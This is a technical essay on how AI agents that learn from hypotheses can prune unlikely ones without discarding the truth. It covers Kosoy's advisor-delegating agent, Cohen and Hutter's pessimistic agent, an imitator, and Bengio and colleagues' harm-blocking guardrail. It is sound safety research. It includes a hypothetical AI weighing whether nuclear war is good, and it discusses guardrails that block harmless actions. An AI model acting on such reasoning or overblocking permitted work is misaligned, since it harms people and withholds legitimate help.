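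Most drops in the true hypothesis's weight are less permanent. If Keepsakes is true, the user keeps rescuing things, and it takes about seven more objects on average to undo a 256-fold fall in the odds. Bengio and colleagues also prove that the weight of the true hypothesis is certain to approach 1 if the observations are independent draws from one distribution and no two hypotheses on a countable list make identical predictions. An agent that had only set the true hypothesis aside would then start using it again. If the agent deletes hypotheses instead, its chance of losing the true one permanently equals the chance that its weight ever falls below the threshold.

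### Deleting rivals raises the weight of the truth

The argument so far concerns the weight of the truth on the full list. Once an agent deletes hypotheses, its weights no longer match the full posterior, but the truth's weight is higher than it would be on the full list. For example, if the truth has a weight of 0.001 and the agent deletes rivals with a combined weight of 0.4, the agent divides the remaining weights by 0.6, and the truth's weight rises to about 0.0017.

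The weight of the true hypothesis is its prior times its likelihood, divided by the sum of that product over every hypothesis on the list. Deleting a rival removes a term from the sum and changes nothing else, so as long as the true hypothesis remains, its weight on the pruned list is at least its weight on the full list. If its weight on the full list never falls below the threshold, its weight on the pruned list won't either.

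A thousand rounds of pruning therefore carry the same total risk δ as one round. This holds whichever false hypotheses the agent deletes, even if it looked at the data before choosing them. Adding hypotheses is different because each new one takes weight from the true one. A designer who plans to add some later has to allow for this when setting the threshold.

### The published bounds

Ville's inequality limits the probability that each of the five pruning rules drops the true hypothesis. In the table, p is the prior weight of the true hypothesis and N is the number of hypotheses. For the rule that uses the ratio to the best hypothesis, the table covers the version that compares likelihoods.

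| Rule | Chance of ever dropping the truth is at most | Setting for a 1% limit with 1,000 equally likely hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold η | η ÷ p | η = 0.00001 |
| Likelihood ratio to the best, z | z × (N − 1) | z = 0.00001 |
| Share of the weight, β | (1 − β) ÷ p | β = 0.99999 |
| Cumulative ratio α | α ÷ p | α = 0.00001 |
| Posterior to prior, r | r | r = 0.01 |

The bound for a fixed threshold follows from the central result, with η in place of δ × p. Kosoy derives nearly the same bound in a different way. With N equally likely hypotheses, an agent can make at most N − 1 deletions before only one hypothesis is left. Each hypothesis it deletes has a weight below η, so if the weights are accurate, the chance that the hypothesis is true is also below η. The total risk of deleting the true hypothesis is therefore at most η × (N − 1).

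Kosoy's figure is an average over which hypothesis is true, so one hypothesis could still have a much higher chance of being dropped when it is true. Ville's inequality, applied to the odds, limits that chance to at most η × (N − 1) ÷ (1 − η) for each hypothesis separately, which is almost the same as Kosoy's figure when η is small.

Sunehag and Hutter compare the truth with each rival in turn. The likelihood of a rival divided by the likelihood of the truth is a martingale that starts at 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 1 ÷ z is at most z. With N − 1 rivals, the chance that any of them reaches it is at most z × (N − 1). This bound is too pessimistic when the rivals resemble each other. Suppose Keepsakes is true and has 999 rivals that all give a rescue a probability of 0.2. Their likelihood ratios against Keepsakes rise and fall together, so the likelihood-ratio rule with z = 0.00001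 has only about a 1 in 262,000 chance of discarding Keepsakes, compared with 1 in 256 for a fixed threshold of 0.00001.

Cohen and colleagues prove the bound for the cumulative ratio. The running total in their rule is at most 1, so any hypothesis with a weight of at least α survives. If the hypotheses in their restaurant example start with equal weights, the chance of ever dropping the truth is at most about 5 in a billion.

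The share rule works in a similar way. If the truth has a weight of at least 1 − β, its rivals together have at most β, so no set that leaves out the truth can exceed β. For an agent that keeps 95% of the weight, the chance of dropping the truth is therefore at most 0.05 ÷ p. This limit is uninformative when p is 0.05 or less, because it is then at least 1.

The bound for Occam's window also weakens as the number of hypotheses grows. At the common setting of z = 0.05, the chance of dropping the true hypothesis is at most 0.05 × 3, or 15%, when there are four equally likely hypotheses. The bound reaches 100% at 21 hypotheses. Occam's window may still rarely drop the true hypothesis from a longer list, but this argument no longer guarantees it.

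### Confidence sequences

The last row of the table does not depend on p or N because the posterior-to-prior rule drops a hypothesis when the gambler's $1 bet against it has grown to more than 1 ÷ r dollars.

Statisticians use the same rule to build confidence sequences. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of sets, one after each observation, with a 95% chance that every set contains the true value. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value only at one sample size, fixed in advance. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) constructs a confidence sequence by keeping every hypothesis whose prior weight is less than 20 times its posterior weight.

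In one simulation, an urn holds 650 green balls and 350 red ones, and the statistician knows only that there are 1,000 in total. The hypotheses are the possible numbers of green balls. After 61 draws, every hypothesis still in the 95% set had more green balls than red, so the statistician could stop and conclude that most of the balls were green.

They also show that the guarantee survives if the statistician never readmits a value that has left the set, because a true value that is in every set is also in the overlap of all of them. For this rule, permanent deletion is therefore as likely to ever exclude the true value as recomputing the set each time, although recomputing can bring it back.

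The guarantee holds for any prior, however badly mistaken, that gives every hypothesis some weight. In the urn, the set shrinks faster when the prior is concentrated near the right number than when it is concentrated far from it. The drawback of this robustness is that hypotheses like the one about milk cartons remain under consideration.

### What the thresholds come to

For 1,000 equally likely hypotheses and a 1% tolerated risk, the fixed threshold is 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, a thousand times lower than the 0.01 cut-off that made the first household's assistant delete Keepsakes.

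A low threshold often delays pruning only slightly. Suppose again that Keepsakes is true and that its 999 rivals all give a rescue a probability of 0.2. At a tolerated risk of 1%, the rivals must fall below 0.00001. This happens once rescues outnumber the objects left in the bin by nine, which takes 15 objects on average. Reducing the tolerated risk to 0.01% makes the threshold a hundred times lower, but the agent needs only five more objects on average. Pruning takes much longer when the evidence is weaker. If the user rescued objects with probability 0.55 under Keepsakes and 0.45 under the rivals, the agent would need about 580 objects to prune at a tolerated risk of 1%.

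Long lists with unequal priors need far lower thresholds. Cohen and colleagues consider a simplicity prior, which treats each hypothesis as a computer program and gives a program of L bits a prior weight proportional to 2⁻ᴸ. A true hypothesis of 100 bits then has a prior of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and a 1% risk of dropping it requires a threshold of about 8 × 10⁻³³. A hundred bits is about 12 characters of text, and an account of someone's values would surely be longer. At 1,100 bits, the prior is too small for the standard 64-bit number format, so the computer rounds it to zero, which deletes the hypothesis even without a pruning rule. Storing the logarithms of the weights avoids this.

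Such thresholds also do little to save computation. With α at 8 × 10⁻³³, the cumulative ratio can keep more than 10³² hypotheses.

Cohen and colleagues suggest a partial remedy: let the agent learn from the person for a while before pruning starts. The analysis can then treat the posterior at that point as the prior. If Keepsakes begins as one of 1,000 equally likely hypotheses and the user rescues eight of the first ten objects, its weight rises to about 0.8. From then on, a threshold of 0.008 carries at most a 1% risk of dropping it if it is true. This works less well if many hypotheses make almost the same predictions as the truth, because the early observations then hardly raise its weight. The designer also doesn't know which hypothesis is true, so can't check that its weight has risen.

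### What the proof needs

The problem must be realizable, since no threshold, however low, can protect a hypothesis that the agent never had.

The agent's version of the true hypothesis must also give each observation the probability with which it actually occurs, because the proof cancels these two probabilities. Suppose the user does want to keep old objects but rescues only 60% of them, while the assistant's version of Keepsakes still predicts 80%. In the earlier example, the expected inverse of the weight is then 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 17 = 8. It should have stayed at 5, so the weight now tends to fall.

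The observations need not be independent, and the agent's actions may influence them. The true hypothesis only has to give the right probability for the next observation, given the observations and actions so far.

The bound requires an exact posterior. Bengio and colleagues expect that a practical system would estimate the posterior with a neural network, and they list the computation this would require and the effect of estimation errors among their open problems. If the computed weight is never less than half the exact one, halving the threshold restores the bound. Errors that build up over time can't be corrected so simply.

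Most of the rules require the designer to have a lower bound on the prior weight of the truth. Cohen and colleagues call this a main weakness of their results and say they can offer no general guidance on estimating that bound. A designer who believes the prior is at least 0.001 will set the threshold at 0.00001 to keep the risk of dropping the truth to at most 1%. If the prior is really 0.00001, the bound on that risk is 100%, and if it is lower still, the agent deletes the truth at the start. The likelihood-ratio and posterior-to-prior rules avoid this problem because their bounds on the risk do not depend on the prior.

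## An agent that deletes hypotheses for good

The agent in Kosoy's 2019 paper on delegative reinforcement learning is designed to permanently delete unlikely hypotheses. Kosoy proves that, with a capable enough advisor and a long enough planning horizon, this agent does almost as well as one that knew the true hypothesis from the start. The proof counts the chance of deleting the true hypothesis among the agent's losses.

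### Traps

Learning theorists measure an agent by its regret, which is how much less reward it can expect than if it already knew how the world works. A trap is a state that makes regret grow in proportion to the time remaining, whatever the agent does afterwards. In Kosoy's example, action a earns 1 every round, while action b leads to a state where the agent earns 0 forever. In a second possible world, the effects of the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can only find out by taking an action that might trap it, so no algorithm does well in both worlds.

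Most guarantees in reinforcement learning (learning to act from rewards) avoid the problem. Some assume there are no traps, and others divide time into episodes and don't count earlier mistakes against the agent in later episodes. Kosoy notes that the usual algorithms with episodic guarantees eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep experimenting. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but not in surgery or when controlling a spaceship.

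### What makes an advisor sane

Kosoy calls the agent's advisor ε-sane if two things are true in every state:

- The advisor never takes an action that loses value in the long run.
- With probability greater than ε, the advisor takes an action that is best in the long run.

If ε is 0.1, a sane advisor might take the best action only slightly more than one time in ten and waste the other rounds on harmless actions. An agent that always let the advisor decide would therefore avoid traps but might get very little reward.

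Earlier versions required more of the advisor. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a forum post from 2017, the agent can't see its rewards and has to learn what the advisor values. The advisor has to prefer the best action to all others and become less likely to enter a trap as the planning horizon grows. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) required only that the advisor be sane, but let the agent see its rewards.

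In the 2019 paper, too, all hypotheses about the world and the advisor share one known reward function. Keepsakes can still be one of them. If the reward is how content the user is each day, Keepsakes could be the hypothesis that throwing out a grandfather's watch permanently lowers the user's contentment, and that the user would never throw it out.

Even the assumption that the advisor acts sanely may fail when the advisor takes over in the middle of another agent's plan. A critic on the forum gave the example of an AI building a nuclear reactor that hands a decision to an advisor who doesn't understand reactors. Kosoy agreed that this was a problem and suggested a shared diary in which the advisor records the reasons for each step. A sane advisor would not build a reactor without a written explanation to work from, so an agent limited to what the advisor might do would have to write one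 too. Kosoy had not turned this idea into a theorem.

### The algorithm

The agent starts with N equally likely hypotheses and divides time into intervals of T rounds. It then works as follows:

1. At the start of an interval, the agent draws one hypothesis at random, using the current weights as probabilities, and adopts the best long-run policy under that hypothesis.
2. In each round, it checks the policy's next action against every surviving hypothesis. If all of them give the advisor some chance of taking that action, the agent takes it.
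3. If any survivor gives the advisor no chance of taking it, the agent hands over the decision.
4. The agent observes the result, along with the advisor's action if there was one, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule.
5. It sets every weight below η to zero and scales up the rest.

For the check in step 2, the agent looks up what each hypothesis predicts the advisor might do, without involving the advisor. If step 5 deletes the hypothesis the agent is following, then for the rest of the interval the agent takes any action that passes the check, and hands over the decision when none does.

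This agent can enter a trap only after it deletes the true hypothesis. Until then, an action passes the check only if the true hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking it, and a sane advisor never enters a trap.

The comments on the 2017 post include a small example with three actions. One is a trap, one earns 0 and does no harm, and one earns 1. The agent doesn't know which is which, so it starts with six hypotheses. The advisor takes the good action 60% of the time and the harmless one 40%. At first, every action is a trap under some hypothesis, so the agent hands over to the advisor. Once the advisor takes the good action and the agent sees the reward, only two hypotheses remain, and both recommend that action. After an average of 1.7 handovers, the agent takes that action forever. If it had kept handing over, it would have earned an average of only 0.6 per round.

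### Why it deletes

Deletion lets the agent take the calculated risks described earlier. Kosoy also needs it for the proof, which uses the information the agent gains from each handover to bound the number of handovers.

Suppose the agent hands the user the decision about a milk carton because under one hypothesis, with weight w, the user would never throw it out. Under every other hypothesis, there is an even chance that the user would. On average, watching the user reduces the agent's uncertainty about which hypothesis is true by about 0.69 × w, measured in natural logarithms. For a weight of 0.001, that is about 0.0007. For a weight of one in a billion, it is less than a billionth, because the agent was already almost certain that this hypothesis was false. An agent that handed over decisions because of such unlikely hypotheses could do so for a very long time and learn almost nothing.

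At each handover, the agent was about to take an action that is best under its sampled hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, a sane advisor takes the action with probability greater than ε. Under another surviving hypothesis, the advisor never takes it, so watching the advisor helps the agent tell the two apart. Kosoy shows that if every survivor has a weight of at least η, each handover reduces the agent's uncertainty by an expected amount at least proportional to η × ε. The initial uncertainty is ln N, about 4.6 for 100 hypotheses, and the agent cannot remove more than that, so the expected number of handovers is at most proportional to ln N ÷ (ηε).

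An agent could take the same calculated risks by setting hypotheses aside without deleting them. Deletion is permanent because of how Kosoy repairs a gap in the proof.

### The imaginary signal

The argument about information requires the weights to be an exact posterior, and they no longer are once the agent changes a weight from 0.0009 to zero without evidence. Kosoy therefore first analyses the agent in an imaginary environment with an extra signal. After each update, the signal identifies the true hypothesis if its weight has fallen below η, and is blank otherwise.

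Suppose the weight of Keepsakes has fallen to 0.0009, below the threshold of 0.001. If Keepsakes were true, the signal would name it, so a blank signal proves it false and Bayes' rule sets its weight to zero. No later observation can reverse this, because the true hypothesis does not change, so permanent deletion is correct in the imaginary environment. If the signal does name Keepsakes, the agent gives it a weight of 1 and follows it from then on.

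The real agent has no such signal and acts as if it always saw a blank one. This makes no difference until the true hypothesis's probability falls below η, which happens with probability at most η × (N − 1). Regret in the paper runs from 0 to 1, so the proof assumes the worst and counts each of these cases as adding 1. The real agent's average regret is therefore at most about ηN higher than the imaginary agent's. The 2017 post uses the same device and describes the true hypothesis as "magically" revealed.

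If the agent observes something that has zero probability under every remaining hypothesis, it must have deleted the true one. The update then requires dividing by zero. Kosoy suggests that the agent could return to equal weights, and adds that its response doesn't matter for the theorem. A household assistant might never discover its mistake this way, because reasonable hypotheses about people rule out very little.

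### The regret bound, term by term

Let h be the planning horizon, roughly the number of future rounds that matter to the agent, and let A be the number of possible actions. Kosoy proves that the agent's regret, averaged over which of the N hypotheses is true, is at most a constant C times the sum of four terms.

| Term | What it covers | Effect of lowering η |
|---|---|---|
| ηN | Deleting the true hypothesis | Falls |
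| t̄ ÷ T | Starting each interval in a worse position because of earlier, recoverable mistakes | None |
| √(T × ln N ÷ (hη)) | Following false hypotheses | Rises |
| (T × ln N ÷ (hη²)) × (1/ε + A) | Handing decisions to an advisor who may choose badly | Rises |

Here t̄ measures how much harm a recoverable mistake can do. In the last row, one factor of 1/η comes from the number of handovers. The other arises because the proof compares the agent with one that drew the true hypothesis, and the real agent's chance of drawing it may be as low as η.

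To balance these terms, Kosoy makes the threshold inversely proportional to the fourth root of the horizon and T proportional to that root. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, each of the four terms therefore falls by a factor of ten. The limit on handovers rises by a factor of ten but falls by a factor of a thousand as a share of the horizon. The designer has to choose η and T in advance for a particular horizon, so the guarantee does not cover an agent that keeps running past that horizon.

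The required horizons can be very long. With 100 hypotheses, ten actions, ε = 0.1, η = 0.001, T = 100 and the unspecified constant C set to 1, the last term is about 9.2 billion ÷ h. Reducing it to 0.1 takes a horizon of about 92 billion rounds, or about 175,000 years at one decision a minute. The theorem shows that an agent can learn in a world with traps if it has a sane advisor, but it is little help in choosing a threshold for a household.

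The bound is an average, so the guarantee is also weaker for any particular hypothesis. Kosoy multiplies the whole bound by N to cover the worst case. At η = 0.001 and N = 100, this raises the deletion term from 0.1 to 10, which is uninformative because regret never exceeds 1. But the deletion term doesn't need the extra factor, by Ville's inequality.

### The trade-off with 100 hypotheses

For N = 100 and ε = 0.1, the threshold affects the two main risks as follows.

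| Threshold η | Chance of deleting the truth, at most | ln N ÷ (ηε) | Expected handovers, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9% | 46,000 | 121,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99% | 460,000 | 1.2 million |
| 0.00001 | 0.099% | 4.6 million | 12 million |

The third column shows how the number of handovers scales. The fourth uses the exact expression in Kosoy's proof, ln N ÷ (η × ln(1 + ε(1 − ε)^(1/ε − 1))), which is about 2.6 times larger at this value of ε. Both columns apply to the imaginary environment, which matches the real one as long as the agent hasn't deleted the true hypothesis.

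If the user made 100 of the assistant's decisions a day, 121,000 handovers would take more than three years and 12 million would take more than three centuries. On these figures, a designer has to choose between a one in ten chance of discarding the true hypothesis and an assistant that in practice never stops asking the user to decide.

In practice, the choice is often much easier. In the example with three actions, with ε = 0.3 and η = 0.001, the same expression allows up to 14,600 handovers, but the agent needs fewer than two. The bound is so much higher because it has to cover lists on which every handover is as uninformative as possible. A low threshold requires few handovers if the advisor's behaviour is informative, as with the rescued objects earlier. It requires a lot of them if many hypotheses make nearly the same predictions, but then deletion is also harder to justify.

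### The optimistic agent

Sunehag and Hutter's agent also deletes hypotheses permanently, but it does the opposite of Kosoy's when it is unsure. At every step, it picks the hypothesis that allows the most reward and follows the best plan under that hypothesis. If the rewards arrive as predicted, the agent is doing as well as any hypothesis on its list allows. If they don't, that hypothesis loses likelihood, and the agent deletes it when its likelihood falls below a fraction z of the highest likelihood.

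Unless this agent deletes the true hypothesis, it eventually gets arbitrarily close to the best achievable value. With 100 hypotheses and z = 0.001, it does so with probability at least 90.1%.

The best achievable value, however, is the best the agent can achieve from its current situation. In the example with three actions, under every hypothesis one of them earns a reward of 1 per round, so the optimistic agent tries one. If it picks at random, it enters the trap with probability one third. Every action then earns 0 forever, so whatever the agent does is optimal, and the theorem holds. Kosoy measures regret from the first round, so it includes all the reward lost by falling into the trap.

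In the pseudocode, the optimistic agent unusually compares each remaining hypothesis with the best one on the original list, even if it has already deleted that one. Suppose z is 0.01, Keepsakes is true, and the user leaves the first four objects in the bin. The likelihood of Keepsakes is then 1/256 of its rivals', so the agent deletes it. If the user rescues the next eight objects, Keepsakes becomes 256 times as likely as its rivals, so the agent deletes them too and has no hypotheses left. That would alert the designer, whereas an agent that compared the remaining hypotheses only with each other would keep the false rivals and give no such warning. However, the optimistic agent has to keep computing the likelihood of every hypothesis it has deleted, so deletion saves less computation than it seems to.

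### Which of two value hypotheses goes first

In a forum discussion of Kosoy's research programme, a critic imagined an AI that gives a 5% probability to nuclear war being good, for example because it would destroy other dangerous technologies for a long time. An agent that draws hypotheses at random, as Kosoy's does, would have a 5% chance of starting a war in each interval. If the agent had an advisor, the safety check would prevent this. Under the hypothesis that war is not good, the advisor would never start one, so the agent would hand the decision to the advisor.

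But the discussion was about how an agent might avoid traps without an advisor. Kosoy expected such an agent to discard the pro-war hypothesis first. Its initial policy would be designed mostly for the more likely hypothesis, that war is bad, so it would lose value much faster if the pro-war hypothesis were true. Kosoy also sketched a formula that multiplies each hypothesis's weight by e^(−β × regret), where the regret is what the agent's policy would lose if that hypothesis were true and β sets how optimistic the agent is. The critic called this a hack because the agent would be assuming, without any particular reason, that the world is favourable.

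The critic's objection seems right for an agent that is learning someone's values. The rule gives a sensible answer about nuclear war because the likelier hypothesis happens to be the right one. The household assistant starts by throwing out old objects, since Order is its likeliest hypothesis, and that policy loses the most value if Keepsakes is true. With β at 10 and a loss of half the possible value, the rule reduces the weight of Keepsakes from 0.001 to about 0.000007 before the user has done anything. The agent would discard the true hypothesis because its current behaviour loses so much value under that hypothesis. Kosoy offered the rule tentatively, and the 2019 agent doesn't use it.

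### Later work

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported the work, acknowledged in its announcement of the paper, *New paper* (2019), that the models make many unrealistic simplifying assumptions. The announcement also describes two results that Kosoy left out of the paper. Under certain assumptions, the agent avoids states in which someone has tampered with its rewards or its advice, much as it avoids other traps. A variant of the agent can prevent catastrophes that the advisor could not prevent alone. The standard agent isn't guaranteed to do this. If a catastrophe could strike at any moment, every delay loses value, so an advisor would already have to be taking the best countermeasures to count as sane.

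Michael Cohen, who worked on the imitation learner and the pessimistic agent, questioned how many environments the 2017 result covers. The result assumes that the agent can reach every state from its starting point, which means discarding any state it can't reach. Cohen pointed out that this might leave only one state. That can happen, but the assumption still allows traps, since a trap is only dangerous if the agent can reach it.

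More recent work obtains similar guarantees without a list of weighted hypotheses. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, treat each round's payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and multiply these chances together. They prove that, in general, any algorithm either asks its mentor constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless, their algorithm's regret and its rate of asking both approach zero over time.

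*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this to agents that must also earn rewards, and to worlds with infinitely many states, whereas Kosoy's theorem requires a finite number. The agent mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm and asks for help in unfamiliar situations. Such an assistant would ask about the first old watch it found because it had never handled anything similar, even if nobody had put Keepsakes on a list. The guarantee depends on what the agent learns in one situation carrying over to similar ones, but an heirloom watch may look very much like a broken one that the user was glad to throw away.

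## Agents that recompute the working set at every step

Three published agents set hypotheses aside instead of deleting them. They choose a new working set before every decision, so the true hypothesis can return if it drops out. The first agent plans for the worst case in its working set, the second acts only as far as its hypotheses agree, and the third blocks any action that is too dangerous according to at least one of its hypotheses.

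### Planning for the worst case

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent chooses its working set by the share rule, so the set always holds more than β of the weight. For each plan, the agent finds the lowest expected reward under any hypothesis in the set. It then picks the plan for which this minimum is highest.

Suppose the household assistant recomputed its working set at every step, with β = 0.95 and its original weights. Order, Thrift and Quiet have a combined weight of 0.999, so the working set excludes Keepsakes. Keepsakes is the lightest hypothesis, so it enters only when the combined weight of the other three is at most 0.95. Three rescued objects are enough to bring it in, because they raise its weight to 0.060.

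Now the assistant finds the grandfather's watch. On a scale from 0 to 1, throwing it out is worth 0.6 under Order, Thrift and Quiet and 0.1 under Keepsakes, while keeping it is worth 0.5 under all four. Before the three rescues, the assistant would have thrown the watch out. After them, it keeps the watch, because the worst case for throwing it out is 0.1 and the worst case for keeping it is 0.5. An agent that averaged over the same weights would still throw it out, because the expected value of doing so is 0.57, which is higher than 0.5.

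A hypothesis is guaranteed a place in the working set only if its weight is at least 1 − β, which is 0.05 here. This setting therefore does little to protect a true hypothesis whose weight might fall to 0.00001 through bad luck. Guaranteeing its place even then requires a β of 0.99999.

The agent also has an advisor. At each step it draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the advisor, using the current weights as probabilities, and calculates the reward the advisor would get if both were true. It hands the decision to the advisor if this reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the advisor and that the chance of a handover falls to zero. They give no limit on how long this takes.

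### Events that have never happened

Cohen and Hutter's main safety result concerns unprecedented events. Suppose nobody has ever thrown out anything from the grandfather's trunk. The agent's list contains the true hypothesis and a doomsday copy of it. The copy makes the same predictions until the assistant throws out something from the trunk, and then predicts zero reward forever.

While the trunk stays full, the two hypotheses assign the same probability to every observation, so the ratio of their weights never changes. A copy that began with a thousandth of the truth's weight still has that fraction years later. As long as the copy is in the working set, any plan that involves emptying the trunk has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore chooses a different plan or, if every plan has a worst-case value of zero, defers to the advisor.

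Nobody has to warn the agent about the trunk, or even know that it matters. The list contains a doomsday copy for every event that a program can recognize within certain limits on time and memory. The chance that the agent ever causes a given event for the first time is at most

(1 − β) ÷ (c × p)

where p is the prior weight of the truth and c is the copy's weight as a fraction of the truth's. If both are 0.001, keeping this chance below 1% takes a β of 0.99999999. At β = 0.95 the formula gives 50,000, so it guarantees nothing.

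The same argument makes the agent avoid harmless novelties. Its list also contains a copy in which all reward ends when the assistant first buys a new brand of washing powder. If simpler hypotheses get more prior weight, this copy has more weight than the copy for some intricate disaster, so the agent avoids the washing powder more reliably than the disaster. The advisor can fix this by buying the powder once. Rewards then continue, which contradicts the copy, so its weight drops to zero. But the advisor has to be the first to try every new thing whose copy has enough weight.

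The theorem also doesn't stop an agent from taking most of the actions that lead to an unprecedented event. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the advisor picks heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns 1 while tails earns 0.5. They prove that the agent ends up with heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. An observer will therefore eventually become 99% sure that the coin is biased, which would be unlikely if the advisor made every choice. If β is close enough to 1, the advisor will probably make the choice that takes the observer past 99%, after a long run of choices by the agent that led up to it.

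The agent's other drawback is the amount of computation it needs. Cohen and Hutter present the agent as an ideal to approximate, since it is practical only when the hypotheses are very simple.

### Acting only as far as the hypotheses agree

The imitator that Cohen and colleagues propose has no rewards to maximize. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any hypothesis in its working set assigns to that action. With the remaining probability, θ, it asks the person.

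If the truth is in the working set, that lowest probability can't exceed the person's own probability of taking the action. Including the times when the person decides, the total probability of an action is at most 1 + θ times the person's own probability. An imitator that has a 10% chance of asking at a given step therefore makes any action at most 10% more likely at that step than it would be if the person always decided, and never takes an action that the person would never take.

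Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on the travel agency example, with its 531,441 hypotheses and α = 10⁻¹⁴. At each step, there is a 3/8 chance that one of the three clients wants a restaurant. A client quits if the recommendations so far are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of tastes as under the client's own. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked the employee 487 ± 53 times per run, and no client quit. A run of that length has about 12,300 requests, so the employee handled roughly 4% of them.

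Updating half a million weights was easy here because the twelve tastes are independent. The posterior splits into twelve small ones with three weights each, so a program needs to store only 36 numbers. Hypotheses about what a person values are unlikely to split this way.

The imitator was still very cautious. After 1,000 steps of one run, the heaviest hypothesis assigned a probability of 0.22 to recommending the second client a photogenic restaurant with a Michelin star, few vegetarian dishes and no unfamiliar specialties. The imitator would make this recommendation with a probability of only 0.11, because a hypothesis with about a four-millionth of the weight was still in the working set.

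### How often the imitator asks

Cohen and colleagues prove a limit on the imitator's questions over its whole lifetime. With A possible actions and a prior weight of p on the truth:

expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ A × (24 ÷ p + 12) ÷ α³

The cube on the left arises because the imitator learns only when it asks. If it saw every choice the person made, the proof would bound the sum of θ². Because it sees each choice only with probability θ, the bound gains another factor of θ. The imitator can keep asking forever even if the sum of θ³ is finite. For example, if it asked with probability 1/√t at step t, the sum would be finite, but it would ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps and continue asking at a decreasing rate.

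Because α is cubed on the right-hand side, making it ten times smaller raises the limit a thousandfold. Since α also has to be below p, the limit grows with the fourth power of 1/p, so halving the prior weight of the truth multiplies it by about 16. In the travel agency, with 17 possible actions, the formula gives about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The sum of θ³ over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768, so the theorem doesn't explain why 487 questions were enough. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on p a weakness and don't know whether a better proof would remove it.

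They also prove that events that would be very unlikely with the person in charge stay unlikely with the imitator. That bound contains the same large factor, so with the travel agency's settings the bound falls below 1 only for events whose probability is exactly zero or has more than 26 quintillion zeros after the decimal point.

An imitator also learns the person's mistakes. In the coin example, it would keep picking tails half the time, even though heads pays twice as much.

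### Blocking an action that any plausible hypothesis considers harmful

Bengio and colleagues designed a guardrail, a separate check on the actions another agent proposes. They compare it to a committee in which one unknown member has the right theory of the world. A majority vote can overrule that member's warning, but a committee that always follows the member who expects the most harm can't underestimate the risk.

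The guardrail chooses its working set by the same cumulative ratio as the imitator, and blocks an action if the probability of harm under any hypothesis in the set exceeds a limit C. Suppose that throwing out the watch does harm with probability 0.9 under Keepsakes and 0.01 under the other three hypotheses, and that C is 0.05. If Keepsakes has a weight of 0.001, the average probability of harm is about 0.011, so a guardrail that used the average would allow the action. With α at 0.001 or lower, Keepsakes is in the working set and the guardrail blocks the action.

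If α is less than δp, where p is the prior weight of the truth, then with probability at least 1 − δ the highest estimate in the working set is at least the true probability of harm at every time and for every action. Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound that needs no working set. This bound is the largest product of weight and harm probability over the whole list, divided by δp. For the watch, with δ at 0.01 and p at 0.001, the bound is 600, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1.

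### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten binary features, and a hidden list determines which features earn reward. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible lists, and the agent begins by considering them equally likely. It sees each arm's features and learns about the hidden list from noisy rewards. If a reward exceeds a certain level, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The agent's goal therefore conflicts with safety, because the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most likely to cause an explosion.

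Each episode lasted at most 25 steps and ended early if a guardrail blocked all ten arms. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail and each limit C.

| Guardrail | Explosions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Working set, α near 1 | Frequent | Higher up to a point, then lower as early explosions cut episodes short |
| Working set, middling α | Similar to the weighted average, sometimes more | Similar to the weighted average, sometimes less |
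| Working set, α near 0 | Few, even at a high C | Low, because it blocks almost every action |
| Weighted average of all hypotheses | None at a low C, frequent at a high one | Generally below the guardrail that knows the truth when C is high |
| Knows the true hypothesis | Almost none at a low C, frequent at C = 0.1 | Generally above the weighted average when C is high |

Even with perfect knowledge, the agent caused explosions at C = 0.1. Twenty-five actions that each have a 10% chance of causing an explosion will cause at least one 93% of the time. To keep the risk for a whole episode at 1%, C would have to be about 0.0004.

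The true list has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless α is below about 0.00098, and limiting the risk of error to 1% requires an α below 0.00001. Bengio and colleagues checked how often the guardrail's estimate was too high, using an agent that picked arms at random. At larger values of α, this happened far more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly with safer arms, where overestimates matter less. At those same values, the guardrail usually underestimated the harm from arms that exploded half the time.

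On this evidence, the working set has no clear advantage over a plain average. Intermediate values of α did about as well as averaging, and values near zero, which the guarantee requires, stopped the agent from doing much. But the experiment used a short game in which all hypotheses started with equal weight. A working set should help more when the true hypothesis has a small weight and predicts a disaster that the others don't, as Keepsakes does with the watch.

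Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem. Some simple hypotheses, like the one about milk cartons, fit any amount of data but still imply that harmless actions are harmful. The pessimistic agent and the imitator can learn from a person that an action is harmless, but this guardrail has no such source of information. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding an advisor who demonstrates harmless behaviour as one remedy.

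### When the record of harm fails

A guardrail has to learn about harm from some record of it. Suppose the assistant's guardrail uses a complaints log to learn what upsets the user. Under one hypothesis, Distress, harm means that the user is upset. Under another, Complaint, harm means that an entry appears in the log. As long as every upset leads to an entry, the two hypotheses give all observations the same probability, so no amount of data changes their relative weights, even if Distress is true.

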